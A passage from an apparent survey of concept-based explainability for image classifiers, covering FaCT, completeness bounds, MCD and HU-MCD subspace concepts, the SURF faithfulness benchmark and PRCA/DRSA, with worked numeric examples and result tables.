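*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoids approximate importance scores by changing the network. It builds the network from B-cos layers, which have no bias terms and multiply their input by weights that depend on that input. A chain of such layers can be written as one input-dependent matrix times the input. A sparse autoencoder at a chosen layer turns the activations into concepts, and the rest of the network receives only the autoencoder's reconstruction. The logit is then exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, at early layers as well as late ones.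 In one picture of a school bus, an early-layer concept for yellow contributed 4.3% of the logit.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that these contributions outperform existing approximate measures of concept importance. An exact sum doesn't restore the proof of optimality, because the weights depend on which concepts are present, so removing one concept can change the contributions of the others. The method also requires a specially built network, so it doesn't help explain an existing classifier.

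### What the choice of attribution can't fix

The theorems only rank attribution methods within one grouping. They don't cover the error that the reconstruction itself introduces.

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, separate this error from the error of the attribution method. They compare the sum of the attributions, plus a baseline, with the original output, and prove that

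attribution error ≤ fidelity error + additivity error

Each error is a root mean square over the inputs. The fidelity error measures the difference between the original output and the output on the reconstruction. The additivity error measures the difference between the output on the reconstruction and the sum of the attributions.

The additivity error is zero if the reconstruction and the remaining layers are linear, apart from constants. Occlusion, gradient times input and insertion (which scores a concept by adding it to an empty representation) then give identical contributions. Otherwise, the three can differ. Kůr and colleagues bound the additivity error in terms of how sharply the output curves and how large the concept coefficients are.

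At the penultimate layer, the attribution error of these methods equals the fidelity error, and only a better grouping can reduce it. Kůr and colleagues also show that the fidelity error is at most the reconstruction error times a constant, so a perfect reconstruction guarantees perfect fidelity. The constant measures how strongly the output can respond to a change in the layer.

When a reconstruction is imperfect, the bound only limits how large the error can be, so the grouping with the lower bound can have the larger error. In the original two-filter layer, keeping only the direction (1, 1) bounds the logit error at about 3.2, while keeping only (1, −1) bounds it at about 6.3. The actual errors are 3 and 2, respectively.

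## Concepts as subspaces: multi-dimensional concept discovery

K-means, PCA and NMF represent a concept as one direction in activation space, whereas MCD, the method of Vielhaben and colleagues, uses as many directions for each concept as seem necessary.

A single direction can only describe a concept that varies only in strength. If every wheel activated two filters in the same proportion, as in (2, 1), (4, 2) and (6, 3), one direction would be enough. But different wheels may produce (4, 1), (1, 4) and (3, 3), which point in different directions but all lie in the plane of the two filters. Puścian (2026), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery in multimodal encoders*, gives the example of cars, which include SUVs, sports cars and ambulances. A method limited to single directions has to split such a concept into pieces, and the reader has to work out that they belong together.

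Vielhaben and colleagues compute contributions to the output only at the penultimate layer. They consider subspaces general enough there because the linear classifier that follows can only use linear structure. At earlier layers, a concept might lie on a curved surface that no low-dimensional subspace fits well.

### Finding the subspaces

MCD collects images, usually of one class, and takes an activation vector from each position in the feature map, as ICE does. It then groups the vectors with sparse subspace clustering, which is based on the idea that a vector in a low-dimensional subspace is a combination of a few other vectors from the same subspace.

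The vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) lie in a plane, and (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 2) lie on a line outside it. Since (1, 0, 0) is equally far from (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), distance gives no reason to group it with either one over the other. But (1, 0, 0) equals (1, 1, 0) − (0, 1, 0), and the two vectors on the line don't help to construct it.

For each vector aᵢ, the algorithm therefore looks for coefficients such that

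aᵢ ≈ Σⱼ rᵢⱼ aⱼ, with rᵢᵢ = 0 and few non-zero rᵢⱼ

The condition rᵢᵢ = 0 excludes each vector from its own combination. Sparsity discourages irrelevant additions, such as (1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 0) − (1, 1, 0), which is zero and could otherwise be added to any combination without changing the result. The similarity of two vectors is |rᵢⱼ| + |rⱼᵢ|, and spectral clustering uses it to divide the vectors into groups with high similarity within each group and low similarity between groups. MCD also discards outliers (apparently about a quarter of the vectors) before the final clustering.

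Next, MCD runs PCA separately on each cluster. A heuristic estimates how many directions the cluster needs, and MCD keeps that many to span the concept. Directions within a concept are orthogonal to each other, but those from different concepts can be at any angle. Whatever is orthogonal to all the concepts goes into the remainder.

### The sum over concepts

Each activation vector now splits into one part per concept and a part in the remainder:

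a = a₁ + … + aₖ + a⊥

As with single directions, multiplying by the class weights w gives the completeness relation:

logit − b = a·w = a₁·w + … + aₖ·w + a⊥·w

Doing the same calculation at each position, before pooling, gives a relevance heatmap for each concept, and the heatmap's average is that concept's contribution. MCD also produces activation maps, which show how strongly a concept is present at each position. The positive parts of the relevance heatmaps had an average correlation of only 0.45 with the activation maps.

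The contributions are meaningful only if the split is unique. Vielhaben and colleagues assume that no two concepts share a direction, and they report that this always held in their experiments. However, this assumption doesn't guarantee a unique split. The lines along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) share no direction, but the vector (1, 1) could be assigned entirely to the third concept or split between the first two. The problem is unlikely to arise when each concept spans a few dozen directions in a layer of 2,048 units, but it could with many large concepts.

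### What the completeness score measures

The class weight vector w splits into a part w∥ within the span of the concepts and a part w⊥ orthogonal to that span. The completeness score is η = 1 − |w⊥|²/|w|², which by the Pythagorean theorem equals |w∥|²/|w|².

At η = 0.5, the two parts are equally long, but the concepts don't necessarily account for half of every logit. For example, let w = (1, −1), with the first filter as the only concept and the second as the remainder, so η = 0.5.

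| Activations | From the concept | From the remainder | Logit (b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (4, 3) | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | −3 | −3 |

The concept accounts for all of the first logit, overstates the second fourfold and misses the third entirely. All three sums are complete.

When the remainder is large, the named concepts may give a poor idea of the decision even though the arithmetic is exact. Kumar and Ahuja make this objection because the remainder has no interpretation that could be shown to a user. The remainder did little harm to the explanation of one picture of a police van. MCD found five concepts at η = 0.5, which might be called windows with livery, livery, blue lights, buildings and tyres. All five contributed positively to the class, and the remainder, which covered mainly the background, counted against it.

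The size of the remainder also depends on the network. Vielhaben and colleagues compared two differently trained versions of ResNet50 and a vision transformer, Swin. For the class "beach wagon", five concepts gave an η of 0.89 in the original ResNet50 and 0.84 in Swin, but 0.49 in the newer ResNet50. Across ten classes, 30 concepts in the newer version covered less of the class weights than three did in the original. They took this as evidence that the newer ResNet50's feature space has a richer structure.

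Another limitation is that η depends only on the concepts' combined span, so merging two concepts or splitting one leaves it unchanged. It can therefore show that an explanation is incomplete, but not whether the explanation divides what it does cover into sensible concepts.

### How many concepts each method needs

Vielhaben and colleagues measured how many concepts each grouping needs to reach η = 0.5 in the newer ResNet50, averaged over ten ImageNet classes. One variant of their method replaces subspace clustering with k-means, another keeps subspace clustering but forces the concepts to be orthogonal, and a third uses PCA on all the vectors at once. The table gives the distance between concepts as a typical angle, converted from radians.

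| Grouping | Concepts needed | Directions per concept | Angle between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace clustering | 4.8 | 44.2 | 68° |
| Subspace clustering, made orthogonal | 4.8 | 44.2 | 90° |
| k-means, then PCA in each cluster | 2.7 | 74.7 | 48° |
| PCA | 146.7 | 1 | 90° |

PCA needed 30 times as many concepts as subspace clustering to cover the same share of the class weights (147 against about five), which Vielhaben and colleagues count as a clear advantage for subspaces. But PCA used fewer directions, 147 against roughly 210 for subspace clustering, if one multiplies the average number of concepts by their average dimension. A reader can't take in 147 concepts, so grouping the directions into about five is useful, but only if each group is one recognisable thing.

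Both methods did much better than chance. A random subspace of 210 directions would cover about 10% of |w|² in this layer.

### Removing concepts from pictures

To compare faithfulness, Vielhaben and colleagues removed concepts from pictures of the same ten classes and recorded the newer ResNet50's accuracy. They assigned each position in a picture to the concept most active there, which gave each concept a region, and removed the regions in order of their contribution to the class score. An inpainting algorithm filled the holes using the surrounding image. This looks more realistic than a grey patch and should keep the inputs closer to pictures the network can handle. Regions assigned to the remainder stayed in place, so the test did not measure the effect of removing them.

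They plotted accuracy against the fraction of pixels removed, because the methods produce regions of different sizes. With both orthogonal groupings, accuracy fell when the first concept was removed and then levelled off, as if the network had used only one concept. Among the other methods, accuracy fell fastest with subspace clustering, ahead of k-means and ACE. In a picture of a golden retriever, subspace clustering separated the head from the fur, while the orthogonal groupings put them together.

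Vielhaben and colleagues attribute the stall to orthogonality, and a small example shows how orthogonality can cause it. Suppose a dog's head gives the activations (4, 3) and its fur gives (3, 4). If the first concept is the head's direction, an orthogonal second concept has to point along (−3, 4). The fur vector then has a component of 4.8 along the head's direction and only 1.4 along the second, so the fur region is assigned to the head concept. With class weights (1, 1), the fur's logit of 7 splits into 6.72 for the first concept and 0.28 for the second. If the concepts need not be orthogonal, head and fur can each have their own direction, and the same logit splits into 0 for the head concept and 7 for the fur concept.

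Both versions of subspace clustering span the same subspace and have the same η, and each version's contributions add up exactly. They differ only in how they divide the span, so this is one of the few experiments that isolates the effect of grouping.

The case against single directions in general is weaker, because the experiment tested ICE only with PCA and not with NMF, its preferred factorisation. NMF directions needn't be orthogonal, so the failure of the orthogonal groupings doesn't show that NMF would have stalled too.

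### When one concept covers the whole object

Vielhaben and colleagues warn that a grouping can produce the sharpest fall in accuracy by putting the whole object into one concept. Plotting pixels instead of concepts on the horizontal axis only partly solves this problem. For example, if a dog's head covers 10% of a picture and its body 30%, and the network recognises the dog from either with 80% accuracy, accuracy stays at 80% until both are removed, then drops to zero.

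| Grouping | First removal | Second removal | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head and body | 80% accuracy, 10% of pixels gone | 0%, 40% gone | 0.20 |
| Whole dog | 0% accuracy, 40% of pixels gone | none | 0.16 |

The whole-dog concept scores better, although only the finer grouping can show that either part is enough. Some of the whole-dog concept's lead comes from drawing a straight line between two points, as if accuracy had fallen steadily as the dog disappeared.

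Deletion curves from groupings of different coarseness are therefore not directly comparable. Vielhaben and colleagues looked for a curve that fell steeply but over more than one concept, and they also judged by eye how broad the concepts were. This is sensible, but it means the ranking wasn't based on the curve alone. Coarseness probably doesn't explain why subspace clustering did better than k-means, because k-means had fewer, broader concepts and its curve still fell more slowly. The comparison with ACE is harder to interpret, because ACE had 25 concepts per class and they were removed in order of their class-wide TCAV scores, since ACE has no contribution scores for individual pictures.

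A formal test for explanations that select part of an input has a related weakness. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) calls an explanation deletion sufficient if the prediction stays the same no matter how much one deletes outside the selected part. An explanation that selects the whole input always passes, because nothing is left to delete. Very small explanations can pass too. For example, a single node passes as an explanation of why a graph contains no cycles, because deleting parts of such a graph never creates a cycle.

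The way a picture is divided affects deletion scores even when the number of pieces is fixed. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tested over 300 ways of making heatmaps on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and three networks. They divided each picture into about 49 pieces, using either a regular grid or colour boundaries. The choice of pieces had a significant effect, while the formula for scoring them had little. They scored heatmaps rather than concepts, but MCD's comparison also uses regions, since it turns each concept into one.

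The results of a deletion test also depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (2024), Bluecher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, who had introduced MCD a year earlier, proposed removing pixels in both orders, least important first and most important first, and subtracting the area under one curve from the area under the other. This gave consistent rankings across 40 ways of replacing pixels. The measure would not penalise a concept that covers the whole object, since removing the background first leaves the prediction largely intact and removing the object first destroys it.

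### HU-MCD: concepts that follow visible objects

MCD's regions are coarse because they come from the grid of the last layer, which is typically 7 × 7 in ResNet50. Vielhaben and colleagues also didn't test whether people could understand them. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) keeps MCD's subspaces and remainder but changes the input. Its method, HU-MCD, cuts 400 pictures per class into segments with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network trained on human-annotated outlines. The method then clusters the activations of whole segments instead of those of grid positions.

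Convolutional networks take rectangular images, so ACE surrounds each segment with filler. HU-MCD instead passes a mask through the network along with the image and discards activations that depend only on hidden regions. This masking scheme normally pads the edges of a segment with the average of neighbouring pixels. With SAM's tight outlines, that padding could turn a car tyre into a uniform patch, so Grobrügge and colleagues apply the mask only after the first convolution, which includes a narrow band of the surroundings. They also shrink segments that cover more than a quarter of the image, because the edge of a large background segment could otherwise reveal the shape of the missing object.

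The number of clusters for a class is the average number of segments per picture. The supplement to *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* lists 11 to 20 clusters for each of the ten classes that Vielhaben and colleagues used, with completeness scores between 0.65 and 0.79. This means that 21% to 35% of |w|² lies outside the concepts.

The human study adapted ICE's matching test, again with five candidate concepts per picture. Its 41 participants also marked which concepts they recognised and described those in a word or two. Grobrügge and colleagues used word vectors to measure how similar these descriptions were, with a higher number indicating closer meanings.

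| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts recognised | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Concepts recognised and described differently from the rest | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| Similarity of descriptions, same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions, different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

People recognised half of MCD's concepts but often couldn't tell them apart. Their descriptions of different MCD concepts were almost as similar as their descriptions of the same concept. ACE, whose concepts are single directions, did better than MCD at matching (p = 0.029). Subspaces alone evidently don't make an explanation clear. Most of HU-MCD's gain over MCD probably comes from the segments.

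Grobrügge and colleagues also tested deletion and insertion on 500 pictures. HU-MCD beat both other methods on deletion. On insertion, its accuracy was at least comparable to MCD's, while ACE did little better than a random order. They concluded that HU-MCD's importance scores are more faithful, but two features of the test complicate this conclusion. First, accuracy is again plotted against the fraction of pixels removed, which favours a concept that closely follows an object's outline over a blocky region that includes some background. Second, HU-MCD did worse on both tests when Grobrügge and colleagues replaced its masking with a grey fill. According to Kumar and Ahuja, HU-MCD also uses masking to delete concepts during the test. If so, the gain may come partly from a gentler way of deleting rather than from better concepts. Using a measure that deletes nothing, Kumar and Ahuja found HU-MCD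 more faithful than MCD only when both used few concepts.

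## A test with random concepts and a benchmark of seven methods

Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF) is the measure on which MCD overtook HU-MCD as the number of concepts grew. Kumar and Ahuja presented it at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2026, together with a comparison of seven concept methods. They had noticed that nearly every new method came with its own test of faithfulness and that nobody had compared the tests. ACE's test deleted concepts by painting image segments grey, MCD's by inpainting, HU-MCD's by masking and CRAFT's by setting coefficients to zero.

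### Objections to deletion

A deletion test has to remove one concept completely and leave the others untouched. Kumar and Ahuja object that nobody knows how to do this. Replacing a pixel or a coefficient with a fixed value, such as zero, doesn't guarantee it. Averaging the output over all the values the deleted part could realistically take would be more accurate, but takes a lot of computation in a space with many dimensions.

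They also object that deletion can push an image or an activation off-manifold, so that it no longer resembles those that occur with real data. A non-linear network can behave unpredictably there, so its output may have little to do with how it handles real images. They cite an attack in which researchers changed a model's behaviour only on unrealistic inputs. Explanations built from those inputs did not reveal that the model relied on undesirable features on real ones.

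The off-manifold objection is serious for deleted pixels and for concepts deleted at early layers. It is much weaker at the penultimate layer, because a linear classifier applies the same weights to every activation. Removing a concept there lowers the logit by exactly the concept's contribution, even if the resulting activation could never occur. SURF works only at the penultimate layer, so it can't replace deletion at early layers, where a replacement is most needed.

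### Objections to rebuilding the layer

ICE's fidelity test rebuilds the activations from the concepts and passes them to the classifier, instead of using deletion. ConceptSHAP, which learns one set of concepts for all classes, has a similar test but trains a two-layer network to rebuild the activations.

A reader sees concepts and their importance scores, but neither test uses the scores. Kumar and Ahuja point out that an explanation could therefore list completely wrong importances without getting a worse result. They also argue that the reader never sees the rebuilding of thousands of activations and couldn't do it, so a good result doesn't show that a person could get from the explanation to the output. Both tests also check only one class per picture, so they miss errors on all the others.

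The complaint about hidden work is less convincing for ICE. Its reconstruction is linear, so someone can calculate the weights vᵢ·w in advance, and the reader only has to do one multiplication per concept. The complaint about importance scores still holds, because a method does not have to show the reader those weights.

### How SURF works

SURF multiplies each concept's coefficient by its importance and adds up the results. For class c, the surrogate's logit is

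ŷ(c) = Σₖ αₖ(c) · uₖ(c)

Here uₖ(c) measures how strongly the class's k-th concept is present in the picture, and αₖ(c) is the importance the explanation gives to that concept. The surrogate has no trainable parameters.

Kumar and Ahuja took this form from the classifier, which can be read as an explanation with one concept per class. The concept is the direction of the class weights, and its importance is their length. In the two-filter layer, the weights (1, −2) have a length of about 2.24, and the picture (3, 1) has a coefficient of about 0.45 along their direction. Multiplying the two gives 1, the true logit.

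They then compare the surrogate with the network on every class, in two ways:

logit error = average of |y(c) − ŷ(c)| over all pictures and classes

probability error = average over pictures of ½ Σ |p(c) − p̂(c)|, summed over the classes

The probability error is the share of the surrogate's probability that would have to move to other classes to match the network's probabilities. It ranges from 0 to 1.

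Either error can be small while the other is large. Suppose a network with 100 classes gives one class a logit of 10 and the rest 0, so the top class has a probability of 99.6%. If the surrogate's logits are all a tenth of the true ones, the logit error is only 0.09, because the logits of the other 99 classes are exactly right. But the top class's probability falls to 2.7%, so the probability error is 0.97. If the surrogate's logits are instead ten times too large, the probability error is below 0.01 and the logit error is 0.9.

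SURF measures what an explanation leaves out or weighs wrongly. Like the sum of contributions, it can't be used to choose between groupings that leave nothing out. With the weights vᵢ·w as importances, every such grouping scores 0 on both errors.

### Three explanations with a known order

Faithfulness measures are hard to test because nobody knows the true faithfulness of a real explanation. Kumar and Ahuja therefore built three explanations whose order from most to least faithful they knew. The first, a perfect explanation, is the classifier itself, written as one concept per class. The second has the same concepts, but with importances drawn at random between 0 and 1. The third also has random importances, and random directions replace the concepts. They tested these on a ResNet50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a set of object pictures with about 100 classes, and averaged the results over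 ten random draws.

| Explanation | Same top class, ICE's test | Same top class, SURF | Logit error, SURF | Probability error, SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 100% | 97.5% | 2.70 | 0.862 |
| Random concepts and importances | 3.3% | 1.3% | 3.17 | 0.883 |

ICE's test gave a perfect score to the explanation with random importances. This was inevitable, because the test doesn't use the importances in its calculation, but it clearly shows the flaw. SURF ranked the three explanations correctly on both errors.

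ConceptSHAP's test did worst. With its usual training, its surrogate agreed with the network's top class 9.0% of the time for the perfect explanation and 97.6% for the fully random one. The set-up may partly explain this. In an earlier version of the paper, Kumar and Ahuja tried a similar two-layer surrogate that received the scores for all classes together, and it agreed with the network 95.8% of the time when the explanation was perfect. When a surrogate needs training, its agreement with the network depends on how well the training worked as well as on the quality of the explanation.

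Much of the jump from 0 to 0.862 probably comes from the size of the random importances. The surrogate's logit for the correct class was off by 83% of its true value on average, which suggests that random importances between 0 and 1 were mostly far too small. Logits that are too small flatten the probabilities, as in the example with 100 classes, and the surrogate still picked the right class 97.5% of the time. Shuffling the true importances between the classes would have shown how much of the jump comes from giving them to the wrong concepts and how much from the wrong scale.

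The check also left out deletion tests, which Kumar and Ahuja had already rejected on other grounds. So it shows that SURF is better than the two rebuilding tests, but not how deletion tests would have performed.

### The benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja then scored seven methods on the same network, with five concepts per class. One of them, CDISCO, finds its directions by singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA. The last column gives the rank correlation between the surrogate's logits and the network's, where 1 means that both rank the classes in the same order.

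| Method | Probability error | Logit error | Same top class | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% | 0.002 |

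They conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. Even for the sparse autoencoder, about a fifth of the probability is in the wrong place.

In the previous table, the fully random explanation, with random directions and random importances, had a logit error of 3.17. ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO all had slightly higher errors. That may be a fair result for ConceptSHAP and CDISCO, since their surrogates almost never picked the right class. It is stranger for ICE and CRAFT, because their surrogates agreed with the network on 98.9% and 90.6% of pictures, which random directions can't do.

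CRAFT's probability error is also close to that of a surrogate that treats all 100 classes as equally likely. If the network gives its chosen class a probability of 0.9, that surrogate's error is about 0.89. CRAFT's concepts evidently contain enough information to identify the class, but its surrogate predicts that class with almost no confidence.

On two other classifiers, VGG11 and InceptionV3, the sparse autoencoder again had the lowest errors (0.567 and 0.226 on probabilities). But it matched the network's top class less often than some other methods did. Its agreement was 62.4% on VGG11, compared with 93.7% for ICE, and 72.0% on InceptionV3, compared with 89.1% for MCD.

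Kumar and Ahuja also tested tasks other than naming objects. On a MobileNetV2 that predicts facial attributes, MCD did best, with a logit error of 2.83 and 96.6% of the attributes correct. The sparse autoencoder had an error of 3.16 and got 81.9% correct, while ICE had an error of 5.55 and got 76.1% correct. The other three methods got 50% or less correct, which is no better than guessing.

The last task was to estimate a person's age with a vision transformer. Only two methods, the sparse autoencoder and CDISCO, could run on it, partly because transformers produce negative activations, which rule out NMF. The sparse autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network's estimates by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6. The network's estimates are off from people's true ages by 5.14 years on average, so an error of 3.67 is moderate.

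### Concepts from one class, pictures from another

Kumar and Ahuja offer two reasons for the poor scores. The first is that all the methods except ConceptSHAP and the sparse autoencoder find a separate set of concepts for each class, using only pictures of that class. SURF uses the logits of every class for each picture. Scoring a picture of a cat therefore involves computing the "piano" logit from piano concepts, which were never fitted to cats and reconstruct a cat's activations badly.

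Bad rebuilding can't fully explain the error. If the class weights are (1, −2) and their direction is the only concept, a picture with activations (2, 1) has no component along that direction, so the concept rebuilds none of it. Yet the true logit is 2·1 + 1·(−2) = 0, and so is the surrogate's. The error depends on whether the concepts cover the directions that affect the class score. Because fur is rare in pictures of pianos, concepts fitted to those pictures may well miss some of these directions, such as one for fur that counts against "piano".

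Sharing concepts between classes isn't enough either. Of the two methods in the benchmark that do so, one came first and the other second to last.

Whether it is fair to judge an explanation on every class depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who asks why the network chose "husky" over "wolf" needs a good explanation of both logits. But people usually look only at the explanation for the predicted class, and with 100 classes that class makes up 1% of the logit error. Most of these methods were designed to explain only the predicted class, so SURF applies a stricter standard than they were designed to meet.

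The other reason is that most methods don't require their concepts to account for the logit. ConceptSHAP aims to preserve accuracy, a weaker requirement. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD need an unnamed remainder to make the sum exact. Kumar and Ahuja set MCD's remainder to zero, so their score for MCD measures how closely the named concepts alone match the output, which the completeness score η can't measure.

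They credit MCD's good result to its subspaces, which let it describe more of the network with the same number of concepts. That is plausible, but five subspaces can contain many more directions than the five that CRAFT uses. In the benchmark, every direction within a subspace has its own importance, and Vielhaben and colleagues needed about 44 directions per concept in one network. The surrogate for MCD may therefore add up a couple of hundred terms per class, while the surrogate for CRAFT adds up five. An explanation can still show five totals, but the reader can no longer get from it to the output by the simple sum that justified the surrogate.

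### Importance scores that aren't in logit units

A linear surrogate works only if each concept's importance is the amount by which the logit changes per unit of that concept. Many importance scores weren't designed to measure this. According to the appendix, Kumar and Ahuja used the weights vᵢ·w for MCD and HU-MCD, which are in the right units. They used TCAV scores for ICE, Sobol indices for CRAFT and, for ConceptSHAP, Shapley values, which divide up a score based on accuracy. They don't describe rescaling any of these three, or say how they set the importances for the sparse autoencoder.

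The two-filter layer shows how this affects CRAFT. The filters contribute 3 and −2 to the logit, so their Sobol indices are 9/13 and 4/13. With coefficients of 3 and 1, the surrogate's logit is 3·(9/13) + 1·(4/13), or about 2.4, while the true logit is 1. If we rescale the first filter's direction to (3, 0), its coefficient becomes 1 and its Sobol index stays the same. The surrogate's logit is then 9/13 + 4/13 = 1, which happens to match the true logit. An arbitrary choice of scale has changed SURF's rating of the same explanation from poor to perfect.

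Sobol indices also can't be negative, and neither can NMF coefficients, so CRAFT's surrogate counts evidence against a class as evidence for it. Because its sum can't fall below zero, it will tend to predict that every attribute is present. This may be why it got only 19.6% of the face attributes right.

Kumar and Ahuja could reply that the importances are part of what the reader sees, so an explanation is unfaithful if the reader can't get from them to the output. This is reasonable if readers are meant to add up the importances. But CRAFT uses its indices to rank concepts, and the ranking can be good even when the sum is useless. The problem is worse for comparing groupings, because a method's low place in the benchmark may be due to its concepts or to the scores attached to them. In the check with random importances, the concepts were perfect, yet the explanation had higher errors than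 MCD on both measures.

An experiment in the earlier version of the paper separates the two. Kumar and Ahuja kept each method's concepts and fitted new importances that minimized the logit error. They used 49 concepts per class and a ResNet50 without the usual pooling before the classifier. For plain k-means, PCA and NMF, the original importances were all 1.

| Concepts | Logit error, original | Logit error, refitted | Probability error, original | Probability error, refitted |
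|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 15.31 | 0.719 | 0.879 | 0.216 |
| NMF | 83.65 | 0.813 | 0.933 | 0.303 |
| ICE | 359.0 | 0.814 | 0.977 | 0.308 |
| CRAFT | 4.260 | 0.780 | 0.799 | 0.420 |
| k-means | 106.8 | 0.979 | 0.120 | 0.534 |
| ConceptSHAP | 2.044 | 0.805 | 0.870 | 0.631 |
| CDISCO | 3.307 | 1.529 | 0.985 | 0.968 |

ICE's logit error fell from 359 to 0.8 with no change to its concepts. Kumar and Ahuja concluded at the time that existing methods may be finding faithful concepts but assigning them inadequate importances. The published version doesn't include this experiment, and its explanation of the poor scores focuses on the concepts.

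With refitted importances, the errors reflect the groupings more closely. PCA did best on both errors, followed by NMF and then k-means. Zhang and colleagues had found the same order with a different measure, network and set of pictures, when they ran the network on ICE's reconstructions. PCA's probability error of 0.216 is substantial even with 49 concepts per class, far more than anyone could take in.

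K-means is the exception to the general improvement, since its probability error rose from 0.120 to 0.534. Its original logits were much too large, which the probability error hardly penalises as long as the top class is right. The refitting then reduced the average error over all the classes but increased it for the predicted class. The same thing happened to k-means, PCA and NMF in an ordinary ResNet50 with pooling, where each class had only one concept, and refitting a single importance couldn't correct a concept that pointed in the wrong direction. The probability error of k-means, for example, rose from 0.170 to 0.838.

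### Choosing the number of concepts

Researchers have mostly picked the number of concepts by convention, for example 10 per class for ICE and 25 for ACE and CRAFT. More concepts should make an explanation more faithful, but people can keep only a few items in mind at once. Kumar and Ahuja suggest plotting SURF's errors against the number of concepts and stopping where the curve levels off.

On the Caltech-101 network, adding concepts steadily reduced the errors of two of the seven methods, MCD and HU-MCD, until the errors levelled off. The sparse autoencoder's errors fell at first and then went up and down. For ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO, extra concepts made little difference or increased at least one of the errors.

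Zhang and colleagues found that adding concepts does improve ICE's reconstruction, bringing the network's output on it closer to the original. But SURF multiplies each new concept by a TCAV score, so another concept can improve the reconstruction and still push the surrogate's logit further from the true one. MCD and HU-MCD, the two methods with smooth curves, are also the two that Kumar and Ahuja are known to have given importances in logit units.

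MCD overtakes HU-MCD as the number of concepts grows, so on this measure Grobrügge and colleagues' claim that HU-MCD's importances are more faithful holds only for short explanations. Short explanations are the ones people can use, and HU-MCD's concepts were also much easier to recognise, so someone who wants about five concepts per class still has good reason to prefer it. The point where a curve levels off can't settle this choice by itself, because adding concepts may keep improving the match with the output well beyond the number a reader can follow.

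## Choosing subspaces by their relevance to the prediction

K-means, PCA, NMF and subspace clustering find concepts from the activations alone, before attribution, so some of the concepts may describe variation that does not affect the prediction. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) first attributes the output to the layer's units, then looks for the subspaces that carry most of that attribution.

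The attribution method determines a context vector c, with one entry per unit. With relevance propagation, cⱼ is the relevance of unit j divided by its activation, or zero if the unit is inactive. With gradient times input, c is the gradient, and with integrated gradients it is the average gradient along the path. In each case, a·c is the sum of the units' relevances.

Let the columns of U be orthogonal directions of length 1 that span a subspace. Then UUᵀa is the part of the activation a that lies in the subspace, and the subspace's average relevance is

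R(U) = E[aᵀUUᵀc]

where E is the average over the data. As with any exact grouping, the relevances of orthogonal subspaces that together fill the layer add up to the same total, here the average of a·c.

### Principal relevant component analysis

Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds the subspace of a given size with the highest R(U). For a single direction u of length 1, the relevance is

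E[(u·a)(u·c)] = ½ uᵀΣu, where Σ = E[acᵀ + caᵀ]

To maximise this while keeping the length of u at 1, one sets the derivative of ½uᵀΣu − ½λ(uᵀu − 1) to zero, which gives

Σu = λu

So u has to be an eigenvector of Σ, and its relevance is λ/2. The best single direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the best subspace of d dimensions.

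If we replace c with a, Σ becomes 2E[aaᵀ], and its eigenvectors are the directions PCA finds without first subtracting the average activation. Unlike PCA, PRCA can have negative eigenvalues, which belong to directions that, on average, are evidence against the class.

The two-filter layer, with a = (3, 1) and c = w = (1, −2), shows the difference.

| Grouping | Directions, before scaling | Relevances | Sum |
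|---|---|---|---|
| Single filters | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 3 and −2 | 1 |
| PCA | (3, 1) and (−1, 3) | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| PRCA | (1, −0.41) and (0.41, 1) | 4.04 and −3.04 | 1 |

With only one picture, PCA returns the direction of the activation. PRCA separates the evidence for the class from the evidence against it as much as two orthogonal directions can. But its first direction alone gives a logit of 4.04, while the true logit is 1, so the most relevant direction isn't necessarily a faithful summary.

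The same happened in a real network. In one version of VGG16, with Shapley values as the attribution, the first PRCA direction had a total relevance of 44.7, while the whole layer had 17.2, so the rest of the layer must have contributed about −27.

PRCA is of little use at the penultimate layer. If c is the same vector w for every picture, Σ has at most one positive and one negative eigenvalue, so PRCA can find at most one direction in favour of the class.

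### Disentangled relevant subspace analysis

PRCA returns one subspace, which may mix several concepts. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) divides the whole layer into K orthogonal subspaces, U₁ to U_K. For each activation vector aₙ, it takes the positive part of each subspace's relevance,

R⁺ₖₙ = max(0, aₙᵀUₖUₖᵀcₙ)

and maximises

M½ over k of [ M₂ over n of R⁺ₖₙ ], where Mₚ(x) = (average of xᵖ)^(1/p)

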